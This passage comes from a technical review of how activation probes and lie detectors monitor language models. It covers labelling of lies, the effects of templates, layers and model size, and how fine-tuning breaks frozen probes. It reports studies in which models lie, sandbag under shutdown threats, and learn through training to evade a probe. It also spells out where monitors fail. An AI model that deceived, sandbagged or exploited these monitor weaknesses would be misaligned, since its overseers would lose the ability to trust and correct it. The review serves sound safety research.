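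Other labels depend on what the model does. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026) uses both kinds. A harmful request in its data is labelled harmful for every model, but a prompt counts as a case of sycophancy only if the monitored model changes its answer to match the user's view. The same prompt can therefore count as sycophancy for Qwen but not for Gemma, and the models tested often disagreed in this way. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) also uses both kinds. Some of its probes predict how hard humans find a question, and others predict whether the model will answer it correctly. The human difficulty labels are the same for every model, but the correctness labels vary because a stronger model fails on fewer questions, and on different ones.

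Lying is even harder to label. A lie is a statement that the speaker knows is false, so the label depends on both the model's answer and its belief, and researchers have to infer the belief.

Behaviour labels give each model its own test set. Suppose a probe catches 90% of lies about a model's abilities and 40% of sycophantic lies, whichever model it runs on. Researchers give two models, X and Y, 1,000 prompts of each kind. Both models lie on 800 of the ability prompts, but X lies on 100 of the sycophancy prompts and Y on 300. The probe catches 760 of X's 900 lies, or 84%, and 840 of Y's 1,100 lies, or 76%. It looks worse on Y only because a larger share of Y's lies are sycophantic.

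### How one study labelled lies

*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, August 2026) describes an attempt to get such labels right. The team collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in 12 settings.

The researchers first asked a question neutrally and took the answer as the model's belief. They then asked again under pressure, such as a role to play, a threat or a user's opinion, and treated an answer that contradicted the first as a candidate lie. In one setting, they told the model in its instructions that it would be shut down and deleted if it played chess too well, and looked for worse moves. OpenAI's GPT-5 then reviewed the candidates, with full information about the correct answers, to remove borderline cases.

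That review changed roughly 25% of the labels. The original labels were based on simple signals, such as a drop in performance under pressure or more agreement after a hint about the user's opinion. But a hint sometimes changes an answer at random, either towards the user's opinion or away from it, and the original labels counted every change towards it as sycophancy. The review changed the largest share of labels, 46%, for self-sycophancy, a model's tendency to favour a message presented as its own.

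Labelling errors like these can make a good detector look bad. Suppose a detector catches 90% of real lies and flags 1% of honest answers. If 10% of the labelled lies on one model are really honest answers, the measured true-positive rate is 81%. If the share is 30% on another model, the measured rate is 63%. Lies mislabelled as honest distort the false-positive rate even more. If they make up just 2% of the answers labelled honest, the detector correctly flags most of them, and its measured false-positive rate rises from 1% to 2.8%. A model that often changes its answers at random may also have more wrong labels, which alone would make its probe look worse.

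GPT-5's verdicts are uncertain too. Hopkins and colleagues compared them with one person's labels on about ten examples per category. GPT-5 and the person agreed on every sycophancy example but on only 70% of the examples in which a model misreported its reasoning. Seven agreements out of ten are compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from 35% to 93%. The researchers say they find it hard to trust even their best labels.

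The share of lies differed widely between models:

| Model | Responses labelled as lies |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 20.1% |
| Qwen3-80B | 23.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 25.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 41.7% |

How often a model lied depended more on the type of scenario than on the model. Every model lied in more than 76% of the sandbagging scenarios, where it had a reason to hide an ability, but in less than about 32% of the sycophancy scenarios.

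Different lie rates can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose a detector has a true-positive rate of 75% and a false-positive rate of 10% on both Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. At the lie rates in the table, 87% of its verdicts would be correct on Qwen and 84% on GPT-OSS, but only 65% of its alarms would be correct on Qwen, compared with 84% on GPT-OSS. The detector would look better on Qwen by the first measure and worse by the second, although its error rates are identical on both models. Hopkins and colleagues avoided this problem in their own detection tests by using equal numbers of lies and truths, but this doesn't make the lies themselves comparable.

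The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether a response was a lie, rather than training probes. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. Those scores are weak evidence of how well a probe would do. The labelling problems matter for probes as well, because training a probe to detect lies requires the same labels.

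### Why a labelled lie may not be a lie

Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations for the poor results on new kinds of lie. Each implies that some of the examples labelled as lies were not lies.

**The model may have no access to the cause of its answer.** In one experiment, the researchers showed a model several examples in which a star marked the correct option, then put the star on a wrong option. The model often chose the starred option and justified it with plausible reasons that never mentioned the star. If the process that writes the explanation has no information about the star's influence, the model is making up a reason without concealing anything, and a detector has no hidden knowledge to find.

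A model that is unsure of its answer may change it reflexively in response to the prompt's wording, without aiming to mislead. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, compare such cases to a stick insect, whose body deceives predators without the insect planning it.

Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini in its prompt that it was Qwen, and found it very hard to get the model to say otherwise. But when they gave it a persona from MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, it almost always dropped the persona once they told it that it could stop role-playing. They conclude that the Qwen prompt may have changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case its claim to be Qwen was false but sincere. Hopkins and colleagues took their factual and role-play scenarios from MASK, and consider the role-play labels less certain than the others.

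Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether prompts from MASK looked like prompts they would get in real use. The Gemini models rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than real users' prompts, but Gemma 3 27B did not. A contradiction on the same prompt could therefore be play-acting in one model and something closer to a lie in another.

In another example, the researchers asked Gemma 3 27B a multiple-choice question about viruses, said that a correct answer would help the user build a bioweapon, and requested only a letter. The model often gave a wrong letter and then added that it had done so deliberately. Labeling the response by its letter alone would count it as deception, even though the user could read the admission. Smith and colleagues warn that a deception test built for one model needs checking by hand before use on another.

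### Templates and default system prompts

Even when the input determines the label, two models may receive different inputs. An assistant model receives each message inside a chat template, which adds markers showing who is speaking, and these markers differ between developers.

Some templates also add text. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives the templates of Dream and LLaDA, two model families that fill in blanked-out tokens rather than writing from left to right. Dream's template inserts a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, telling the model it is a helpful assistant, while LLaDA's template has no system prompt. A researcher who gives both models only a user's question is therefore testing them on different texts.

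Some differences remain even when every model gets the same system prompt. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the same prompt takes up 19 token positions in Qwen and Llama but 16 in Gemma, which has no system role, so the instruction goes in the user's message. Llama's template also adds a date, which the researchers left out of their comparison. All of these differences affect the score of a probe that averages over every token.

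Three of the model updates that Shire and Kim studied changed the prompt format as well as the weights. Llama 3.1 has a default system block that Llama 3 lacks, Qwen2.5 has a different default system text from Qwen2, and OLMo 2 went from plain text to a chat template.

With an old probe that averaged over the user's message, and its old threshold, the false-positive rate after a model update more than doubled on Llama, rose almost sixfold on OLMo and barely changed on Qwen. With a probe that read the last token of the template, the rate fell by at least half on Llama and Qwen and changed by less than a factor of two on OLMo. The Llama update therefore seemed to cause more false alarms with the first probe and fewer with the second. The choice of token may not fully explain this difference, because Shire and Kim also chose the layer afresh for the second test.

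Running the same weights with and without the chat template is one way to measure the effect of prompt format. *As a Language Model* (2026) does this to study how models refer to themselves. Comparing a probe's error rates in the two conditions would show how much they depend on the template, although a model trained on chat may behave oddly without one.

### The token and the layer

The instruction "read the final token" is also ambiguous, because prompts for different models end differently. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* shows that a prompt formatted for Qwen2.5 ends with a line break after the word "assistant", one for GPT-OSS ends with that word, and one for DeepSeek-R1 ends just after a marker that opens the model's reasoning.

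Even on one model, a probe's error rate can depend heavily on which token it reads. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes a probe on Qwen3 that separates short-term from long-term choices. Its error rate was about 7% on the line break at the end of the template, but 0.8% on the last token of the choice itself, only a few tokens earlier.

One response is to probe each model at the token that works best for it. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) uses the marker that closes the user's turn for Gemma 3 and the last token of the prompt for Qwen. This gives each model a good probe, but the two probes are no longer made in the same way.

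The choice of layer can change which lies seem detectable. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained the same kind of logistic-regression probe on Mistral Small 3.1 at 20% and 66% of the model's depth. In a game where the model had to convince a user of something false about itself, the AUROC rose from 0.76 at the shallower layer to 0.84 at the deeper one. On deliberately wrong answers to hazardous questions, it fell from 0.64 to 0.31, well below chance. If two models are probed at different depths, an effect of the layer could therefore look like a difference between the models.

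A property may become readable earlier in one model than in another, so using the same relative depth in every model, though simple, can make the comparison unfair. Choosing the best layer for each model avoids this if the choice is made on data separate from the test set. Mishra and colleagues instead tested every second layer on their test answers and reported the highest AUROC. In the median case, eight layers were statistically hard to tell apart from the best. If eight equally good layers had independent errors, picking the highest score would add about 1.4 standard errors, or 0.04 for the Llama probe. The real gain is probably smaller because layers in one model tend to make similar errors. Even so, testing more layers gives more chances of a high score by luck, which can favor models with more layers.

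### Sampling error in false-positive rates

Suppose a detector raises 10 false alarms on 1,000 harmless prompts. The measured rate is 1%, but the true rate could be noticeably higher or lower. The lower end of the 95% range is the rate p at which 10 or more false alarms would occur only 2.5% of the time:

Σ C(1000, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)^(1000 − k) = 0.025, summed from k = 10 to 1,000

The solution is about 0.5%. The upper end is the rate at which 10 or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time, about 1.8%.

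| Harmless prompts | False alarms | 95% range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.5% to 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.8% to 1.2% |

With 1,000 prompts, a researcher could see 10 false alarms whether the actual false-positive rate is 0.5% or 1.8%. The top of that range is almost four times the bottom. On model A from the running example, the true-positive rate is 66% at the lower false-positive rate and 82% at the higher one.

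The threshold adds a similar amount of noise if it is also set using 1,000 prompts. Shire and Kim reduce the effect of luck by averaging over 1,000 random splits of the prompts, but many studies use only one split.

A fourfold difference in false alarms between two model families in a small study can be pure chance, especially if someone has picked out the most extreme pair. Suppose a probe works equally well on two models. A researcher sets each model's threshold on 1,000 harmless prompts and counts its false alarms on 1,000 others, with no prompts shared between models. The count averages 10, with a variance of about 20, half of it from variation in the threshold. In about 6% of such comparisons, one model will have at least four times as many false alarms as the other. With six such models, the highest count will be at least four times the lowest about 36% of the time.

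Alpman and Altun measured this noise using 250 safe prompts from XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. They repeatedly split the prompts in half, set a threshold for a 5% false-positive rate on one half, and measured the rate on the other. For mean-shift probes trained on the monitored model, the typical rate was 4.8%, but in one split out of 20 it reached about 10% or more.

A researcher needs about 2,300 harmless prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between true rates of 1% and 2%. For rates of 1% and 1.5%, the number rises to about 7,700. Both figures assume separate prompts for each model and thresholds fixed in advance.

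Testing both models on the same prompts can make it much easier to tell whether their detectors' false alarm rates differ. Suppose one detector raises 10 false alarms and the other 20. If the 20 include all of the first 10, the detectors disagree on 10 prompts, and only the second raises a false alarm on each of them. If the true rates were equal, the probability of such a one-sided result would be 0.2%. If the same totals came from sets that don't overlap at all, the detectors would disagree on 30 prompts, split 10 to 20, and the probability of a split at least that uneven would be about 10%.

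Similar prompts provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Alpman and Altun's sycophancy data have 600 prompts, half of them for testing, but only 32 underlying claims. If results on the same claim had a correlation of 0.2, the 300 test prompts would provide about as much information as 66 independent ones.

### Controls for a fair comparison

The cleanest comparison of model families uses labels that depend only on the input, the same texts for every model, and several thousand harmless prompts. The researcher sets each threshold on a separate set of harmless prompts and publishes the score for every item, so that others can compare the models prompt by prompt.

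Alpman and Altun control the prompt format by using each model's own template, switching off any separate reasoning mode, and fixing the date in the Llama and OLMo templates. They always read activations from the last token of the prompt at 60% of the model's depth. A second run with plain text would show whether the result depends on the templates. Researchers who instead tune the token and layer for each model should try the same number of options for every model and choose among them without using the test data.

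Behaviour labels need more work. One judge should apply the same rules to every model's responses without knowing which model wrote them, and people should check far more than ten examples per category. Reports should also give separate results for each kind of lie. Weighting the two kinds equally removes the apparent eight-point gap between models X and Y, giving each a true-positive rate of 65%.

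A comparison of families also needs several models from each. The lie rates of GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B differ by 16 points, while those of GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-235B differ by less than 6. Someone who tested only one GPT-OSS model could report a large or small difference from Qwen, depending on which model they chose.

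## How pre-training and model size change what a probe can read

Two models can have learned different things even when their probes use the same texts, labels and prompt format. A probe can't flag a false statement if the model's activations don't distinguish it from a true one. Probes on two families might therefore make different errors because one family has learned the monitored concept better.

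Llama and Qwen differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to test this idea, so it is better to compare a model with earlier versions of itself. Olmo's developers publish checkpoints, copies of a model's weights saved at intervals during training. A model's checkpoints all have the same architecture and the same d. If a refitted probe's error falls steadily from one checkpoint to the next, training must have changed what the activations contain.

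### One model at several points in its training

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, made this comparison on two sizes of Olmo 3. Their truth dataset pairs short true and false statements from Wikidata5M, a public collection of facts. For example, one pair has the true statement that Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army and the false statement that he served in the Marine Corps. For each checkpoint, they trained a logistic-regression probe on the last token's activation, using up to a million labelled statements, and tested it on 36,000 others. They report the probe's error as one minus the AUROC, so 0.5 is chance and 0 is perfect.

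| Olmo 3 model | Early checkpoint | End of stage 1 | Released base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.286 (10,000 steps) | 0.151 | 0.111 | 0.096 |
| 32B | 0.177 (15,000 steps) | 0.103 | 0.072 | 0.062 |

These changes would greatly affect how many false statements a detector catches. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, a probe with a 1% false-positive rate would catch 6% of the false statements at the 7B model's early checkpoint, 19% at the end of stage 1 and 27% in the released base model.

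The error depends on more than the amount of training. It fell from 0.151 to 0.105 during stage 2 of the 7B model's pre-training, which had only about 3% as many steps as stage 1. The mix of text and the learning rate both change between the stages, so the drop may not be due to the text alone.

A high error also doesn't show what the model learned. An early checkpoint may not know where Darnell served, in which case no probe could help, or it may know but represent truth in a way that a linear probe can't pick up.

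Post-training lowered the error further at both sizes, and supervised fine-tuning alone produced nearly all of the gain. Post-training also lowered the error for Qwen2.5 in a test with 100,000 labels, where the error on the assistant version was between 0.60 and 0.87 times the error on the base model at every size. Some of this gain may come from the prompt format, because Wu and Wei gave base and assistant models the same chat template and read a token at its end, and base models have had less training on such templates. These results all come from refitted probes, and a frozen probe can do much worse after post-training.

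### How error depends on size and labels

Wu and Wei tested the checkpoints as a side experiment in a larger study of 20 base models from five families. They built six datasets, covering truth, sycophancy, policy violations, harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that an agent reads). The labels depend only on the text. Besides the last-token probe, they trained a larger linear probe that reads every layer at every token.

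With a million labels, the error falls as a power of model size:

E(N) = A · N^(−α)

N is the number of parameters in billions, A is the predicted error at one billion, and α sets how quickly the error falls. For the all-layer probe on truth, Qwen2.5 has A = 0.147 and α = 0.216, so doubling the model's size cuts the error by 14%.

With fewer labels, the error lies between chance and this floor:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N)

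D is the number of labels, and B sets how many the probe needs. For Qwen2.5, B is about 3,400. On the 7B model, which has 7.6 billion parameters, the law gives an error of 0.32 with 1,000 labels and 0.14 with 10,000, approaching a minimum of 0.095 as labels are added. A probe on a larger model has a lower minimum error and needs fewer labels to approach it.

Wu and Wei tested the size law by fitting it to a family's smaller models and predicting the error of the next size up. The prediction was within 25% of the measured error in 72% of cases, compared with 49% when they assumed that the next model would have the same error as the last one.

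Probe error fell as model size increased for every task, model family and type of probe, but by very different amounts. On Qwen2.5, doubling the size cut the all-layer probe's error by 25% for harmful requests and by 11% for policy violations. On Gemma 4, it cut the error for policy violations by only about 3%.

Noisy labels could produce such flat results. If 8% of the labels in a balanced test set are wrong at random, even a perfect probe has an AUROC of only 0.92, whichever model it reads. Label noise might therefore have hidden real differences between the six base models that Shire and Kim tested on Aegis prompts. The evidence is mixed. Wu and Wei suspect that their policy labels, some of which come from Aegis, are noisier than their other labels. But the laws they fitted for Qwen2.5 allow for a fixed minimum error, and that minimum came out at or near zero.

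### Five families at the same size

Setting N to 8 in each family's law shows how the families would compare at the same size. The figures are for the all-layer probe on truth.

| Family | Fall in error per doubling of size | Error at 8B, a million labels | Error at 8B, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 24% | 0.057 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 4 | 21% | 0.072 | 0.20 |
| Ministral 3 | 7% | 0.086 | 0.23 |
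| Qwen2.5 | 14% | 0.094 | 0.32 |
| Olmo 3 | 11% | 0.106 | 0.30 |

With a million labels, the error on Olmo 3 is nearly twice the error on Qwen3.5. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, then at a 1% false-positive rate the Qwen3.5 probe would catch 46% of false statements and the Olmo 3 probe 29%. The errors differ by about 0.05, which is similar to how much the error on Olmo 3 7B fell between the end of stage 1 and its release. Differences in pre-training could therefore plausibly be large enough to explain the gap.

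The gap would be much wider with 1,000 labels, with AUROCs of 0.89 on Qwen3.5 and 0.68 on Qwen2.5. Many probe studies use about that many labels, so some of the differences they find between models may reflect how many labels each model needs. The effect should be smaller for last-token probes, which need far fewer labels. On Qwen2.5-7B, the last-token probe gets halfway from chance to its floor with about 100 labels, while the all-layer probe needs about 2,100.

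The slopes for Ministral 3 and Olmo 3 are uncertain because they rest on only three and two model sizes, respectively. When Wu and Wei fitted the law to pairs of neighbouring Qwen2.5 sizes, α ranged from −0.08 to 0.57. The estimates at 8B are more reliable because Ministral 3 and Olmo 3 each include a model close to that size.

These results are a poor basis for comparing developers. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5 both come from Alibaba, yet the gap between them is 0.037, about three-quarters of the full range across the five families. The last-token probe did worse on Qwen1.5, an older generation, than on any other family at a similar size. A finding that probes work badly on "Qwen" might therefore mean only that they work badly on older models.

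Larger models also have activations with more dimensions, which give a probe more numbers to work with. In Wu and Wei's data, the number of dimensions predicts the error about as well as the number of parameters does, so comparing models of different sizes can't separate the two effects. The checkpoints show that the error can fall by more than half while the number of dimensions stays the same.

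Even the number of parameters is ambiguous for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. One Qwen3.5 model has 35 billion parameters and uses 3 billion per token. Its last-token probe had an error of 0.044, between the 0.028 that the family's law predicts for 35 billion parameters and the 0.089 it predicts for 3 billion.

### Prompted lies on 31 models

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute compared lie detectors on a wider range of models, from 2 billion to a trillion parameters. They gave each model trivia questions under 64 system prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that induced lying, about 5,000 samples in all. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, so missed lies are unlikely to be due to the model not knowing the facts. However, this also means that each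 model had a different set of questions.

They tested four detectors:

- Apollo Research's deception probe, which averages scores over the tokens of the response.
- A new probe that asks the model whether it lied and reads the activation at its yes-or-no answer.
- A classifier that asks 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and uses the probabilities the model gives to each answer.
- GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the conversation and the model's written reasoning and judges whether it lied.

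Cooney and colleagues trained the first three from scratch on each model and set each threshold so that about 1% of ordinary responses would exceed it. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates.

All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, as measured by the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks. The rank correlations ranged from 0.41 to 0.71, and squaring them gives the share of the variation in ranks that capability accounts for, which leaves 50% to 83% unexplained.

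GPT-5.5 Pro, which isn't a probe, has the highest correlation. The results for each model give correlations of 0.52 for the Apollo probe and 0.54 for the follow-up probe, so capability explains just under 30% of the variation in the probes' ranks. With only 31 models, the true correlations could be between about 0.2 and 0.7.

Models with the same capability score show how much else matters.

| Capability index | Model | Apollo probe | Follow-up probe |
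|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | GLM-5 | 94% | 90% |
| 50 | MiniMax-M2.7 | 83% | 84% |
| 42 | GLM-4.7 | 95% | 93% |
| 42 | Qwen3.5-27B | 95% | 93% |
| 42 | Qwen3.5-122B | 86% | 92% |
| 42 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85% | 87% |
| 39 | Gemma 4 31B | 95% | 68% |
| 39 | MiMo-V2-Flash | 83% | 83% |
| 14 | Llama-3.3-70B | 84% | 74% |
| 14 | Qwen3-4B | 64% | 68% |

Probe accuracy often differs by about 10 points between equally capable models, but these differences don't closely follow model family. The Apollo probe's accuracy differs by 9 points between the two Qwen3.5 models, almost as much as between GLM-5 and MiniMax-M2.7.

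Gemma 4 31B is the most informative case because the Apollo probe matches its best result in the study there, while the follow-up probe matches its worst. If the model hadn't learned to distinguish lying from honesty, both probes should have failed. The follow-up probe's poor result must therefore have some other cause, such as a badly placed threshold or a weak signal at the token it reads.

Balanced accuracy can't be used to distinguish these causes, because it depends on the threshold. When Cooney and colleagues replicated the Apollo probe, they found that the original code had set the threshold using scores for individual tokens, although the detector scores whole responses. Correcting this lowered the true-positive rate on role-play scenarios from 96% to 73%, with no change to the probe.

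These results apply to models that were told to lie. Both probes did much worse on models trained to lie.

### A proposed minimum size for detecting wrong answers

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, propose a minimum model size for probes that detect hallucinations, here meaning wrong answers to trivia questions. They tested seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters on 500 questions each and concluded that models below 400 million parameters have no reliable signal in their activations.

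Their own results don't support that threshold.

| Model | Parameters | Questions answered correctly | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117M | 13% | 0.677 |
| Pythia-160M | 160M | 10% | 0.583 |
| Pythia-410M | 410M | 21% | 0.668 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4B | 33% | 0.726 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5B | 29% | 0.705 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9B | 44% | 0.660 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7B | 64% | 0.671 |

The probe on GPT-2 Small, the smallest model, does as well as the probes on the two largest. Only the probe on Pythia-160M comes close to chance, and that model answered just 48 questions correctly, which gives the probe's AUROC a standard error of about 0.045. Each figure is the best of five token positions, at the model's best layer, so all of them are probably somewhat too high. Results from only the position before the answer begins don't support a size threshold either, because GPT-2 Small still scores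 0.619 and Pythia-6.9B 0.603.

The four Pythia models are useful for comparing sizes because they all trained on the same text, the Pile. Probe AUROC rises up to 1.4 billion parameters and then falls. But the behaviour labels depend on each model's own answers, so the test changes with the model. A small model that answers one question in ten correctly may get only the easiest ones right, and a probe could detect that a question is easy without detecting anything about the answer.

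### FAR.AI's detectors on Llama and Qwen

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, studies the effect of model size when lie detectors help to train the model. The researchers fitted a linear probe to the middle layer of each of five Llama 3 and six Qwen3 models, and used it to check truthful and deceptive responses to the same prompts. A reliable labeller judged the responses the probe flagged, and a cheap labeller, which usually preferred a convincing lie to the truth, judged the rest. The researchers then used these judgements to train each model with reinforcement learning.

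The probe's threshold was set to catch 99% of the lies in the labelling data. After training, 34% of the responses from the 1-billion-parameter Llama were lies that the probe missed, compared with 14% for the 405-billion-parameter Llama. These percentages can be far above 1% because the training rewards lies that the probe misses. Undetected lies also became rarer as Qwen3 models got larger, though the trend was noisier when the threshold was set to catch fewer lies.

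The fall from 34% to 14% depends on the probe, but also on how well the reward model learned the labellers' preferences and how far reinforcement learning exploited them. Since the researchers fixed the true-positive rate, a better probe would have a lower false-positive rate, and Hollinsworth and colleagues report that this rate did fall as models grew.

They also tested one large model from each family, with thresholds that catch 90% of lies. The probe flagged 0.3% of honest responses on Llama 70B and 1.9% on Qwen 32B. Probes they trained on other datasets flagged 3.7% to 14% on Llama and 43% to 67% on Qwen.

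The Llama model is more than twice as large as the Qwen model, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model family. But with suitable training data, the probe separates lies from honest responses well on both models, so both clearly represent the difference. Qwen's far larger increase in false alarms therefore probably comes from how its probe generalizes to new data.

### What a controlled test would vary

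Size, training text, developer and release date tend to change together from one family to the next, and a difference in one can offset a difference in another. For example, the probe on Olmo 3 32B had an error of 0.103 at the end of stage 1, close to the 0.111 on the finished 7B model. Those two errors alone aren't enough to distinguish a large, partly trained model from a small, finished one.

A controlled test would train models with one architecture and change one thing at a time. The Pythia models already vary in size while sharing the same training text, and the Olmo 3 checkpoints vary in the amount of training at a fixed size. The mix of text still needs a comparison that holds both size and amount of training fixed. For post-training, Roy and colleagues recommend comparing the base and assistant versions of one model, as Wu and Wei did for truth.

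Researchers would also need to train the same model more than once from different random starting weights. Wu and Wei's all-layer probe needs about 850 labels to get halfway to its floor on Qwen2.5-14B, but about 1,360 on the larger 32B model. Without repeated training runs, researchers can't tell whether such a reversal, or a small gap between families, is more than chance.

Researchers should also ask each model the test questions directly, so that they can compare probes on questions that every model answers correctly. If the gap in probe errors between two families disappeared on those questions, it would be due to differences in which facts the models had learned. If the gap remained, the models would have to differ in how they represent truth, or in how well the probe reads it.

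Wu and Wei found that their laws fit the miss rate at a 1% false positive rate about as well as they fit the AUROC, but they don't report how that miss rate differs between families. A controlled test should report this difference.

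## How fine-tuning and model updates move a probe's scores

A refitted probe gets new weights whenever the model changes. Developers may instead update a model and leave its detector alone, with the old weights and the old threshold. The same text then produces a different activation, h′ in place of h, and its score changes by

w·(h′ − h)

A change in the activation affects the score only through its component along w, the probe's weight vector. A small change along w can therefore multiply the detector's false alarms, even though a much larger change at right angles to w would have no effect.

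### Shifts, stretches and turns

An update can add roughly the same amount to every score, stretch the scores, or rotate the direction that separates the two classes so that it aligns less closely with w. The table shows how each change affects model A from the running example when the threshold stays at 2.326.

| Change to model A | AUROC | False positives | True positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.983 | 1.0% | 75% |
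| Every score rises by 0.5 | 0.983 | 3.4% | 88% |
| Every score grows by a factor of 1.2 | 0.983 | 2.6% | 86% |
| The class direction turns by 30° | 0.967 | 1.0% | 61% |

Shifting or stretching every score leaves the AUROC unchanged, but a turn lowers it. Suppose the activations of each class form a round cloud with a spread of 1 in every direction, and the centres of the two clouds are a distance D apart. If the probe points straight from one centre to the other, the mean scores of the two classes differ by D. An angle of θ between the probe and that line reduces the difference to D·cos θ but leaves the spread unchanged. On model A, D is 3, so a turn of 30° cuts the difference to 2.6.

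Even then, the AUROC falls by only 0.016, while the detector loses 14 points of sensitivity. Real updates usually combine these changes. They can also move one class's scores further than the other's or add random variation to the scores, both of which affect the AUROC.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, measured how far real updates turn the class direction. Tsatsos used the 450 prompts of XSTest to train probes for harmful requests on four base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, then applied the probes unchanged to two successors of each model. One was the developer's own chat model. The other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek had distilled by fine-tuning the base model on text from its larger R1 model.

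The direction from safe to unsafe prompts turned by 17° to 35°, yet the change in AUROC on XSTest was between −0.011 and +0.027. On the distilled models, the cosine formula predicts that the old probe keeps 82% to 86% of the separation that a refitted probe achieves, but it kept 88% to 98%. Part of the turn was probably at right angles to the probe's weights, where it has no effect on the score.

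Distillation turned directions unrelated to safety about as much as the safety direction. Tsatsos built 38 of these from labels such as whether a prompt starts with "How". The angle between two models' class directions is therefore a poor guide to whether an old probe still works.

False alarms increased even though the AUROC held up. At their default threshold, a predicted probability of 50%, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but harmful-sounding prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% of them on the distilled models.

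### AUROC after quantization and LoRA

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) reports a much larger test of frozen probes on the assistant versions of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The test covered two broad types of update that developers commonly apply to finished models.

Quantization makes a model cheaper to run by storing its numbers less precisely, for instance with 4 or 8 bits per weight instead of 16. It isn't supposed to change the model's behavior.

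LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a cheap form of fine-tuning. It leaves each weight matrix W as it was and trains a small correction:

W′ = W + BA

B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns. Duan used r = 16. For a square matrix in Qwen2.5-7B, where d is 3,584, the correction has about 115,000 trainable numbers, compared with 12.8 million numbers in W. Developers can keep the correction separate, as an adapter, or merge it into W. QLoRA trains the adapter on a quantized model.

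Duan's four monitors were meant to detect harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations, and requests that the model should refuse. Each probe read the last token of the prompt at one of six layers. With five training subsamples for each probe and twelve kinds of update, the full design had 2,880 combinations, or cells. Duan completed 2,520 of them because some quantized versions of Gemma weren't publicly available. A big drop is a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05.

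| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | AUROC below 0.70 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in 8 or 4 bits (INT8, NF4) | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weights quantized with GPTQ or AWQ | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Weights and activations in 8 bits | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

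Quantization rarely damaged a probe, while all three forms of LoRA often did. According to Duan, this is because quantization is meant to preserve the model's outputs, while fine-tuning has no such constraint. Preserving the outputs seems to keep the activations nearly the same too.

The percentages are less certain than the number of cells suggests, because the LoRA and QLoRA rows come from only four trained adapters per model. Merging an adapter produces almost the same model again, and the different layers and subsamples share the same adapters. The gap between quantization and fine-tuning appears on both models and is too large for this to matter, but the smaller gap between LoRA and QLoRA is less certain.

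The type of monitor mattered about as much. Across all updates, big drops occurred in 57% of cells for monitors of personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for refusal.

The fixed cutoff of 0.05 AUROC for a big drop exaggerates some of these differences. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both classes, a monitor that starts at the personal-information median AUROC of 0.848 reaches the cutoff after losing 19% of the separation between its classes, while one that starts at the refusal median of 0.993 reaches it after losing 35%. The median loss of separation was about 31% for personal-information monitors, 12% for both harmful-request and high-stakes monitors, and 8% for refusal monitors. Personal-information monitors are still clearly the most fragile, but the other three types are close together.

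One of Duan's adapters was trained to remove personal information from text, which may have changed the activations that the privacy monitor read. But training a behaviour doesn't necessarily break the probe for it. Another adapter was trained on refusals, and the refusal monitor stayed comparatively stable.

Duan trained new probes on the updated activations in 42 cells to find out whether the information had disappeared. In the median cell, the new probe recovered 98% of the lost AUROC. The activations still separated the two classes, but along a direction that the old probes' weights no longer matched. Corrections fitted on unlabelled text also repaired many of the probes.

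### False alarms at the old threshold

Duan recorded how many real cases a probe could catch at a 1% false-positive rate, but not how the false-positive rate changed when the threshold stayed fixed. Shire and Kim measured this by setting each threshold for a 1% false-positive rate before the update, then testing the old probe and threshold on 18 combinations of a public model update and a dataset.

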